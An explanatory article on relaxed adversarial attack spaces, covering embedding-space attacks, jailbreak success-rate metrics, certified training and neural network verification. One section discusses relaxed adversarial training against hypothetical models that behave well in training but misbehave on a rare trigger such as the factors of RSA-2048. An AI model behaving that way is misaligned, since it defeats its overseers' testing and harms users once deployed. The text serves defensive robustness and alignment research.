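# When Attacks in a Relaxed Space Predict Vulnerabilities in the Real Input Space

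## What a relaxed attack space is and what it could predict

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an input chosen to make the system fail. Altered pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph, and an oddly worded prompt can get a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. Developers want to find such inputs before attackers do, but the search is hard. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try. There is also nothing halfway between one token and the next, so a search cannot approach a successful attack in small steps.

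So researchers often attack something easier. A language model first replaces each token with a vector, the token's embedding, and does all further processing on the vectors. Someone with access to the model's internals can shift an embedding by any amount in any direction, and can use calculus to find the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. The result may be a set of vectors that no text produces. Other researchers alter hidden states (the vectors that a network computes at its intermediate layers, also called activations) or the list of features by which a malware detector describes a program. Others have a second AI system act as the human attacker. In each case, it is an open question what we can infer from an attack's success or failure about attacks that a person could carry out.

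### Real inputs, relaxed inputs and the gap

Let $S$ be the *real input set*: the inputs an attacker could actually deliver, such as text, working programs or physical objects. Let $R$ be the *relaxed set*, the larger or simpler set that researchers search instead. A map $\varphi$ takes each real input to its image in the relaxed space. For text, $\varphi$ just looks up the embeddings. Finally, let $s$ be a score that is below 0 when the system fails. There are now two worst cases,

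$$m_S=\min_{x\in S}s(\varphi(x)),\qquad m_R=\min_{z\in R}s(z),$$

and the *gap* is the difference $m_S-m_R$.

A *realizable attack* is a real input that scores below 0, and a *proxy attack* is a point in the relaxed set that scores below 0. Some proxy attacks, called *spurious attacks* or false alarms, have no realizable counterpart. The opposite error is a *missed attack*, a realizable attack that searching the relaxed set does not reveal.

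*Containment* holds when every realizable attack has an image inside $R$. The simplest way to ensure this is to make $R$ large enough to include the images of all real inputs. Under containment, $m_R$ is a minimum over a set that includes the image of every attack considered in $m_S$, so $m_R$ cannot exceed $m_S$ and the gap cannot be negative.

The map is easy to follow only from real inputs to the relaxed space, because every token has an embedding but almost no vector is the embedding of a token. The notation also relies on a real input and its image getting the same score. This is true by construction for embeddings, because the model computes its output from the embedding. In a driving simulator, the score only approximates what would happen on a road, so a simulated crash can differ from a real one even when the simulator includes the right situation.

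### A word with three forms

Suppose an attacker of a film-review classifier can write one word as "film", "movie" or "picture". In a simplified example with two-dimensional embeddings (real ones have hundreds or thousands of dimensions), these three forms are at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Checking all three is easy, but a review with 30 such words has $3^{30}$ variants, about 200 trillion, which makes a relaxation attractive.

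One candidate is the convex hull of the three points, which is the filled triangle with those corners. A cruder one is the box $[0,2]\times[0,2]$. Boxes require little computation, and a verification method called interval bounds relies on them. Both sets contain all three forms. An attacker might also search a ball of radius 1 around the original word at $(0,0)$, which contains none of the alternatives. The lowest scores for three possible scoring functions are as follows.

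| Score | Three real forms | Convex hull | Box | Ball of radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3-x-y$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.59 |
| $1-2xy$ | 1 | −1 | −7 | 0 |
| $1.5-x$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With the score $3-x-y$, the classifier is safe on every real form, and the lowest score over the hull equals the lowest score over the real forms. This holds for any score that is linear in the coordinates, because a linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner and the corners are real words. The box has an extra corner at $(2,2)$, where the score is −1. A word at that point would have to be both "movie" and "picture", so this attack is spurious.

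With the score $1-2xy$, even the hull produces a false alarm. Each real form has a coordinate equal to zero, so it scores 1, but the midpoint between "movie" and "picture" is $(1,1)$, which scores −1. Neural networks are not linear, so shrinking the relaxed set to the hull will not in general remove spurious attacks.

The score $1.5-x$ leads to the opposite error, a missed attack. The form at $(2,0)$ scores −0.5, so the attacker wins by writing "movie", but the lowest score in the ball is 0.5, at $(1,0)$, so a search of the ball misses the attack. Failures begin 1.5 units away from the original word. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, calls this distance pointwise robustness, the smallest perturbation size at which a classifier stops being robust around a given input. A ball of radius 2 would restore containment and catch the attack, but the score $1-2xy$ has a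 minimum of −3 over that ball, which is another false alarm.

### Prediction, coverage and transfer of hardening

Someone who reports results from a relaxed space may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

- *Prediction*: a proxy attack implies that a realizable attack exists.
- *Coverage*: the absence of proxy attacks implies the absence of realizable ones.
- *Transfer of hardening*: training a model to resist proxy attacks makes it more resistant to realizable ones.

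Containment gives coverage when the search is complete, meaning that it finds a proxy attack whenever one exists and otherwise proves that none exists.

If every real input has its image in $R$ and the lowest score in $R$ is at least 0, then no real input scores below 0. However, a negative score in $R$ does not imply that any real input scores below 0. The box had a minimum of −7, for example, while every real form scored 1. Containment alone therefore gives no reason to expect that an attack in $R$ predicts a real vulnerability.

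Proxy attacks may still predict real vulnerabilities statistically. If the models most vulnerable to proxy attacks are also the most vulnerable to ordinary prompts, then the proxy ranks models usefully, even if every individual proxy attack is spurious. Only experiments with both kinds of attack can establish whether the two vulnerabilities go together.

Coverage depends on the search as much as on the set. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient from some starting point and stop after a fixed number of steps. Suppose the score is $1.5-x^2$ and a search of the whole box starts at $(0,0)$. The gradient there is zero, so the search never moves and returns a minimum of 1.5. It misses the attack at the form $(2,0)$, which scores −2.5, even though the box contains that form. If an incomplete search finds no attack, the result is evidence that none exists, but not a guarantee, and the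 strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

### Training as a min-max problem

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks found against it, so that it learns to resist them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put this in the form that most later work uses. The first step is to specify an attack model, a precise definition of the attacks that the system should resist. Training then becomes the problem

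$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $(x,y)$ for an example and its correct label drawn from the data $D$, $\Delta$ for the allowed perturbations and $L$ for the loss, a measure of error. The inner maximization looks for the worst perturbation against the current weights. The outer minimization changes the weights to reduce the loss at that perturbation. Ordinary training has no inner step and only lowers the average loss on unperturbed examples.

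If $\Delta$ is a relaxed set, the training improves the relaxed worst case but not necessarily the real one. Suppose that training on the box turns the score $1-2xy$ into $1.5-x$. The worst case over the box improves from −7 to −0.5, but the worst case over the real forms drops from 1 to −0.5, so a model that was safe is now vulnerable. Because the box contains every real form, raising its minimum score to 0 or above would have ruled this out, but a negative minimum does not guarantee that the real forms are safe.

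Hardening can also transfer where coverage fails. Suppose training on the small ball changes the score from $1.5-x$ to $3-x$. The attack at $(2,0)$ was never in the ball, but it now scores 1 instead of $-0.5$, because the change that helped inside the ball also happened to help outside it. Whether real networks generalize this way is an empirical question, and *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* warns that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Experimenters therefore test hardened models on *held-out attacks*, meaning attacks they did not use in training.

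### What the usual numbers measure

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 30 of those, its robust accuracy is 60%. An incomplete search gives only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy for the set of perturbations, because it may miss some that would cause more errors.

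The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its aim, and it can vary greatly depending on which of the two is counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompts that get chat models to comply with requests they should refuse, distinguishes several versions. One averages over all attempts, another counts a harmful goal as achieved if any of $N$ attempts succeeds, and a third counts it if any of several variants of the attack succeeds. For example, if an attack is tried ten times on each of two goals and succeeds only once in total, the average is 5% and the any-of-ten rate is 50%.

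If each of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of $p=0.01$, where the chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90, even though the attack itself is no better. The formula does not apply to attackers who learn from each refusal. Two attacks can also make the same number of attempts but use very different amounts of computing. For chat models, a judge, usually another model, has to decide whether an answer counts as a success.

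*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, and argues that two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its own. Comparisons between proxy and real attacks can easily fail these conditions. For example, if a gradient attack on embeddings succeeds on 90% of goals after thousands of steps, and a prompt attack succeeds on 5% after one try, the difference reflects both spurious attacks and unequal effort, and the two rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

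### Pseudo-inputs

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, proposed relaxing the attacker's task for a different reason. They worried that a model might behave well throughout training and then do something terrible in a rare situation. Adversarial training could help if an adversary found that situation first, but some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had managed to factor. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that makes it misbehave.

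Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe the input instead. Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*. For example, the adversary can write "the input contains a factorization of RSA-2048" without factoring anything. Christiano required that it remain feasible for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find a bad pseudo-input if there is one. In the terms used above, the relaxed set must not be so large that every model fails somewhere in it, and the search must be close to complete. To meet the first condition, Christiano wanted to restrict the form of the descriptions. The restriction would allow "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because the second description already specifies the failure.

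*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) formalized the proposal. The overseer is an "amplified" version of the model $M$. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the simplest case as a human who answers questions with access to $M$. The overseer first names a pseudo-input on which $M$ is particularly likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether $M$ is in fact unacceptable there. If so, training penalizes $M$.

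Hubinger then replaced the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities. A pseudo-input becomes a predicate $\alpha$, true of some inputs and false of others, and the scheme approximates the probability of failure in deployment by

$$\max_{\alpha}\ P(\alpha(x))\cdot P(M\text{ fails on }x\mid\alpha(x)),$$

with $x$ drawn from the inputs the model will meet in use. If one input in a million contained the factors of RSA-2048, and the model failed on 90% of those, this predicate would contribute $9\times10^{-7}$. Far-fetched descriptions now get little weight automatically, so nobody has to forbid them by hand. The adversary also no longer has to prove that a matching input exists. That matters for another of Hubinger's examples, a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019 nobody knew whether there was one.

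The product can never exceed the true probability of failure, and it equals that probability when $\alpha$ covers every failing input. A commenter on the post noticed that a predicate true of all inputs meets this condition trivially. The adversary then doesn't need to find anything, and the result depends entirely on the estimate of $P$. Christiano had regarded building a good adversary as the most fundamental obstacle, and Hubinger acknowledged that the 2019 version moves much of that difficulty into the probability model.

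Hubinger had reasons to think the job would be easier in the relaxed space. An amplified version of $M$ should have all of $M$'s knowledge, including which conditions $M$ responds to. It would also be uncertain by default, so an opaque model could not pass merely because no one had found a fault in it. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that there be a competitive model transparent enough for the overseer to clear with confidence. Hubinger later described training the model jointly to perform its main task and to lower the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

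Another commenter doubted that the adversary's task had become easy, because proposing is classically much harder than checking, as finding a proof is harder than verifying one. The adversary has to propose the dangerous situation, whereas the deployed model only has to recognize it when it arrives, and may not represent in advance that it would misbehave there. The commenter also outlined a reply from a conversation with Hubinger. Except for models that turn bad only when they get more information or more time to think, a model that would misbehave in some situation has perhaps already represented that situation internally, and an adversary who can read the model can copy it out. This seems right for the RSA-2048 trigger, provided that the trigger is legible. But the reply doesn't cover the excepted models, and it makes the whole scheme depend on tools for reading networks.

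In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presented a more concrete attempt, which aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. The researchers expected this to count as a form of relaxed adversarial training. One method approximates the first layer's activations with a normal distribution, then computes the best-fitting mean and covariance for each subsequent layer through to the output. In principle, this could estimate the probability of events too rare to find by sampling. If a catastrophe required 20 independent features to be active together, each with probability 1/100, the estimate would be $10^{-40}$. In experiments up to that point, the Alignment Research Center had not beaten baselines built on importance sampling, a standard technique that draws more samples where failures are likely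 and then corrects for the extra draws.

In 2018, Christiano also suggested that the adversary might directly control part of the model's internal computation. Latent adversarial training puts this idea into practice. The limits on that control are hard to set because the adversary should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but with too much control it can make any model fail.

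## Neural network verification: interval bounds, false alarms and certified training

In *neural network verification*, researchers try to prove that no allowed change to an input alters a classifier's decision. To do this, they relax the values inside the network rather than the inputs. The input is usually an image, and a typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The images within this limit form the real input set $S$. The score $s$ is the *margin*, the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any wrong class. If the smallest margin over $S$ is above 0, no allowed change can fool the network. The proof does not cover larger changes, even if they affect only a few pixels.

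Computing the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, so exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A verifier instead follows the whole set of images through the network at once. At each layer, it replaces the complicated set of values that the layer can produce with a larger, simpler set. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the larger set may include activations that no true input can realize, but must never exclude one that a true input can. Verification researchers call this containment *soundness*. A positive margin throughout the final set therefore proves that the margin is positive for every image in the original set, while a negative margin may be a false alarm.

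### A false alarm in a small network

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=1.5-\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x),\qquad x\in[-1,1],$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$ is a function that many networks apply between layers. Let $f$ be the margin. For any $x$, one of the two relu terms is 0 and the other is $|x|$, so $f(x)=1.5-|x|$. The true minimum is 0.5, at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and the network is safe.

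*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1,1]$, so the hidden values $a_1=\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $a_2=\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ both lie in $[0,1]$. The lower limit on the output is $1.5-1-1=-0.5$, which occurs at $(a_1,a_2)=(1,1)$. But $a_1=1$ requires $x=1$, and $a_2=1$ requires $x=-1$, so no input produces this pair and the alarm is false. Real inputs reach only two edges of the square $[0,1]^2$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$.

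The error arises because the network uses $x$ twice and interval arithmetic treats the two uses as independent. When each input appears only once, intervals can be exact. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives the example $y=2-\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, where intervals yield the true range $[0,2]$. Real networks, however, use every value many times. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) reports that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, so the error usually grows exponentially with depth.

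The *triangle relaxation* preserves some of the connection. If the input $z$ of a relu lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the output $a$ satisfies

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of relu on that interval. Here $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so $a_1\le (1+x)/2$ and $a_2\le(1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds gives $a_1+a_2\le 1$, so $f\ge 0.5$, which is the true minimum.

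Splitting the input at 0 also works, even with plain intervals. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, $a_2$ is 0 and $a_1$ is at most 1, so $f$ is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half.

Triangles do not remove every false alarm, because they treat each neuron separately. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ in two neurons and outputs $0.25+\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$. The output is always 0.25, but at $x=0$ the triangles allow the first neuron to be 0 and the second to be 0.5, which gives an output of −0.25.

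### Branch and bound and counterexample-guided refinement

A verifier that uses only a relaxation is *incomplete*. It can prove that a network is safe, but a negative lower bound doesn't show whether the network is safe or vulnerable. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes how *branch and bound* makes the verifier complete. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the smallest margin. An ordinary attack gives an upper bound, because the margin of any real input is at least the minimum. If the lower bound is above 0, the region is safe. If the attack finds a real input with a negative margin, the network is vulnerable and the search ends. Otherwise the verifier splits the region and repeats both steps on each part.

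An image has too many pixels for splitting the input to be practical, so verifiers usually split on a neuron. A neuron is *unstable* if the verifier's bounds on its input lie on both sides of 0. In one branch the input is negative and the neuron outputs 0, and in the other the input is positive and the neuron passes it on unchanged. The neuron is linear in each branch, so it no longer needs a relaxation. With $k$ unstable neurons there may be $2^k$ combinations to check, so verifiers run with a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image.

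*Counterexample-guided refinement*, first developed to verify hardware and software, uses the false alarm to determine how to tighten the relaxation. The verifier finds the lowest point in the relaxed set and checks whether a real input produces it. If so, it has found an attack. If not, it adds a constraint that the point violates and tries again. In the example, the lowest point is $(1,1)$, which would require $x=1$ and $x=-1$ at once. One constraint that excludes this point is $a_1+a_2\le 1$, which links the two neurons and holds for every real input. With this constraint, the minimum is 0.5 and the proof succeeds. A constraint that excluded even one real input would break containment and invalidate the proof.

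An alarm is easier to test when it comes with a candidate input. The triangle relaxation keeps $x$ as a variable, so its lowest point includes such an input. For the network with two cancelling neurons, that input is $x=0$, where the network outputs 0.25, so it is not an attack. The interval method gives only hidden values, and finding out whether any input produces them can be as hard as the original problem. With enough time, branch and bound still settles every alarm by finding either a proof or a real attack.

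### Certified training

Networks that resist attacks well can still be practically impossible to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping each pixel's change within a limit. The limit was 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The network classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under strong attacks, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. Müller and colleagues found a likely reason in a similar network, where 65.5% of the neurons were unstable under interval bounds, which leaves far too many branches to check.

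*Certified training* changes the network so that proofs become possible. It uses a relaxation to bound the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training estimates that loss with an attack. The loss is computed from the lowest output the relaxation allows for the correct class and the highest outputs it allows for the other classes, or from bounds on their differences, so it is never below the true worst case. Researchers measure *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network's answer stays correct.

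In Müller and colleagues' experiment, only 1.2% of neurons were unstable after training with interval bounds, and a plain interval verifier proved nearly as many images safe as a much more precise one. The interval-trained network in *CTBENCH* withstood attacks on 56.10% of images and had a certified accuracy of 55.99%, which leaves about 11 of the 10,000 test images undecided. On a network like this, most interval alarms correspond to real attacks, whereas on the network trained with PGD, an alarm gives almost no information about whether a real attack exists. Both cases use the same method and the same limit on pixel changes, so how well a relaxed attack predicts a real one depends on the network as well as on the relaxed set.

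### The paradox of certified training

Since tighter relaxations prove more, they might be expected to train better networks too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five relaxations and found the opposite. They differ mainly in the shape that they put around an unstable relu:

- IBP uses a rectangle and forgets all connections between values.
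- hBox also uses a rectangle for unstable neurons, but handles linear layers exactly.
- DeepZ uses the upper line of the triangle and a parallel line below it.
- CROWN uses the same upper line and chooses one of the triangle's two lower lines, whichever encloses less area.
- CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound.

The table gives their results for a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with brightness changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure tightness, the researchers recorded how many images each relaxation could certify on an ordinary network as the allowed change grew. A higher number means a tighter relaxation.

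| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 29.0% and the best tighter relaxation reached 24.3%. CROWN-IBP (R) slightly outperformed IBP in one of the six comparisons, but no tighter relaxation did so consistently. Jovanović and colleagues also proved that the best possible weights for a strictly tighter relaxation achieve at least as high a certified accuracy as the best possible weights for a looser one. Good weights for the tighter relaxation therefore exist, but training fails to find them.

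They attributed this to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity. Suppose a network outputs $\mathrm{relu}(x+w)+1$ for $x\in[-1,1]$, where $w$ is a weight between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. CROWN also gives 1 when $w\le 0$, but for $w>0$ it switches to the other lower line and its bound becomes $w$. When $w$ is just above 0, the bound is close to 0 and its gradient favours a larger $w$, even though a tiny decrease in $w$ would raise the bound to 1.

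The other property is *sensitivity*, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, an interval bound changes piecewise linearly, while the bounds from DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials. According to the paper's formula, the degree of these polynomials can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

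The two properties fit the overall pattern, since IBP is the only method without a problem with either. But they don't explain the whole ranking, because CROWN-IBP (R) has problems with both and still beats DeepZ, which has a problem with only one. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the modified versions outperformed IBP.

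Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that this average is continuous and flattens local optima. To train on it, they tried random changes to the weights in opposite pairs and moved the weights according to which change in each pair lowered the loss. The table below shows certified accuracies for a small network, all measured with the same precise verifier. DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN.

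| Data and largest change | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

Intervals do better in every row under ordinary training, while the tighter relaxation does better under smoothed training. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes much of the paradox, although Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may contribute. Intervals still give the best result for the larger change on each dataset, perhaps partly because smoothing's 256 random trials per step give only a rough estimate of the right direction. A faster version of smoothing, which averages gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights,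 beat the best interval-based methods on five-layer networks. The tight bounds took too much computation to use on the seven-layer network used for most of the record results.

The paradox also has limits. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that training with tighter relaxations produced better networks when the attacker was limited by the total (Euclidean) size of the change rather than by the change to each pixel, or when the per-pixel limit was very small. However, they measured accuracy under attack, while the original paradox concerns certified accuracy.

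### Training on sets that leave out real attacks

Interval training penalizes the network for every spurious attack in the box, and avoiding these attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Several methods reduce the penalty by mixing relaxations with attacks, but most of them don't preserve containment during training. The final proofs remain valid because a separate verifier with a sound relaxation checks the finished network.

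COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) runs attacks inside the network. It computes a region containing every hidden state that an allowed image can produce, then searches that region for the point that most raises the loss. This is a concrete case of Christiano's idea of an adversary with control over a model's internal computation, where the allowed changes to the image limit that control. During training, the attack starts at the input and moves through the network layer by layer. Each stage adjusts only the layers after the attack, so they learn to withstand spurious points, which no allowed image can produce, but the earlier layers never learn to produce fewer of them. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, point out that interval-like methods therefore cannot certify the result, which needs an exact solver that takes far more computation. Training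 a four-layer network took almost two days.

Mao and colleagues proposed a successor, TAPS, which uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and runs PGD attacks inside the resulting box of hidden states for the rest. The box makes the estimated loss too high, and the attacks, which can miss the worst point, make it too low, so the errors partly cancel. TAPS also trains both parts together. If the attack point lies at one end of an interval, that end receives the full training signal. The signal shrinks as the point moves inward and reaches zero by the middle. The first part can then learn to move the ends where the attacks find high loss.

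An experiment on MNIST shows that a network can resist attacks even when a verifier can rarely prove it safe. A network trained with the TAPS loss alone withstood attacks on 94.5% of the test images, but the verifier proved only 17.5% safe and took an average of 817 seconds per image. When the TAPS loss was combined with the ordinary interval loss, the network withstood attacks on 94.0% of the images, and the verifier proved 93.6% safe in an average of 7 seconds each. In both cases, hardening the network against attacks on its hidden states also made it robust to attacks on the images.

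SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, shrinks the box at the input instead. It runs a PGD attack to find a damaging image, draws a box around it that is a fraction $\lambda$ of the allowed width, shifts the box to fit inside the allowed set, and computes interval bounds for that box alone. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary interval training, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ was 0.05. A box this small leaves out nearly all the allowed images, and an attack outside it would not show up in the loss.

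MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, is simpler still. Its loss is a weighted average,

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}},$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss at an attack on the real input and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the loss from interval bounds over the whole set. It worked about as well as the more elaborate methods. The designers of SABR and TAPS had aimed for a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss, but De Palma and colleagues found that a better estimate did not necessarily give a better network. They argue that the important thing is being able to adjust the balance between attack and relaxation.

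The best relaxation for proving differs from the best one for training. A proof needs a set that contains every real attack and as little else as possible, whereas training needs a loss that gradient descent can reduce without constraining the network too much, even if the underlying set omits most real inputs. Müller and colleagues showed how the two interact by reducing $\lambda$ and checking the networks with verifiers of different precision. The share of images that a plain interval verifier could certify fell quickly, even though training itself used intervals. The share certified by a more precise branch-and-bound verifier rose at first, because the networks were more accurate, and fell only when $\lambda$ became very small.

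### The cost in ordinary robust accuracy

A certificate is valuable only if the network is also good at its task. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with certified training, using the best of several sound relaxations, and found that certified training usually gave higher error rates, even under attack. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was up to 25 percentage points higher on unaltered images and up to 15 points higher under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the differences reached 35 and 20 points. On MNIST with a limit on the change to each pixel, however, the best certified network made fewer errors under attack.

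The gap grew as the researchers allowed larger changes. It also grew as they moved the classes closer together in an artificial task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres. In both cases more neurons became unstable, and the relaxation is loosest for unstable neurons.

Mixed methods have narrowed the gap for small changes. The next table gives results, in percent, for seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images, and EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training. The figures come from *CTBENCH*, except those for AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) developed in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

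| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 | 78.7 | 35.9 | about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.2 | 72.4 | about 0 | 79.0 | 42.5 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 65.6 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| TAPS | 74.4 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
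| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

With changes of up to 2/255, MTL-IBP loses about 5 points under attack relative to PGD, while plain interval training loses 16. With 8/255, it matches PGD under attack but is more than 6 points behind EDAC, and its clean accuracy is about 25 points lower. A stronger attack could reduce the 72.4% for PGD by an unknown amount, but no attack within the limit can push MTL-IBP below 64.4%. Whether this guarantee justifies losing 10 points of clean accuracy depends on how much one trusts today's attacks.

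### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2025 and 2026

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table at both limits. It starts from a "teacher", a network that has already undergone adversarial training, and trains a "student" with the same architecture. The student is trained on attacked images to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the unaltered ones, while an interval loss keeps it verifiable. At 8/255, the student was still considerably less accurate than the teacher, by 20 points on clean images and 5 points under attack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) introduced a related method, CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. At 2/255, CC-Dist's published results are 64.6% certified accuracy, half a point lower than AD-CERT's, and 81.6% clean accuracy, more than two points higher.

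Differences this small are hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods the same way and compared them over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Well-tuned older methods came much closer to the new ones than earlier papers had suggested. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images they report results for. When Kaulen's team chose settings on separate images instead, the results for 2/255 were always worse, so published figures probably overstate how well these methods would do on new images.

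Certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 52.9% with interval training in 2021 to 65.1% in 2026. At 8/255 it barely changed for networks with ReLU neurons, from 35.0% to 35.8% over the same period. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%, from SortNet, a 2022 design with 54.8% clean accuracy. SortNet doesn't need to relax its hidden layers because its structure ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. A margin above $2\varepsilon$ therefore proves that the prediction cannot change. At 2/255, SortNet reaches only 56.9% certified accuracy, well behind the methods that train with intervals and attacks.

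## Image classifiers: pixel perturbations against stickers and patches

The certificates in the previous section concern an attacker who can slightly change every pixel of an image, which requires access to the digital image after the camera has taken it. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can usually access only the sign, and can put a sticker on it. Small pixel changes are only a stand-in for this attack, so robustness to them is useful here only if it also makes the classifier more robust to stickers.

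### Why a sticker lies outside the pixel ball

The per-pixel limit from the previous section lets the attacker replace an image $x$ with any image in the *pixel ball*

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x+\delta:\ |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\},$$

where $i$ runs over the colour values of all the pixels. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. Another version limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. Changes this small hardly alter what a person sees, so the correct label stays the same.

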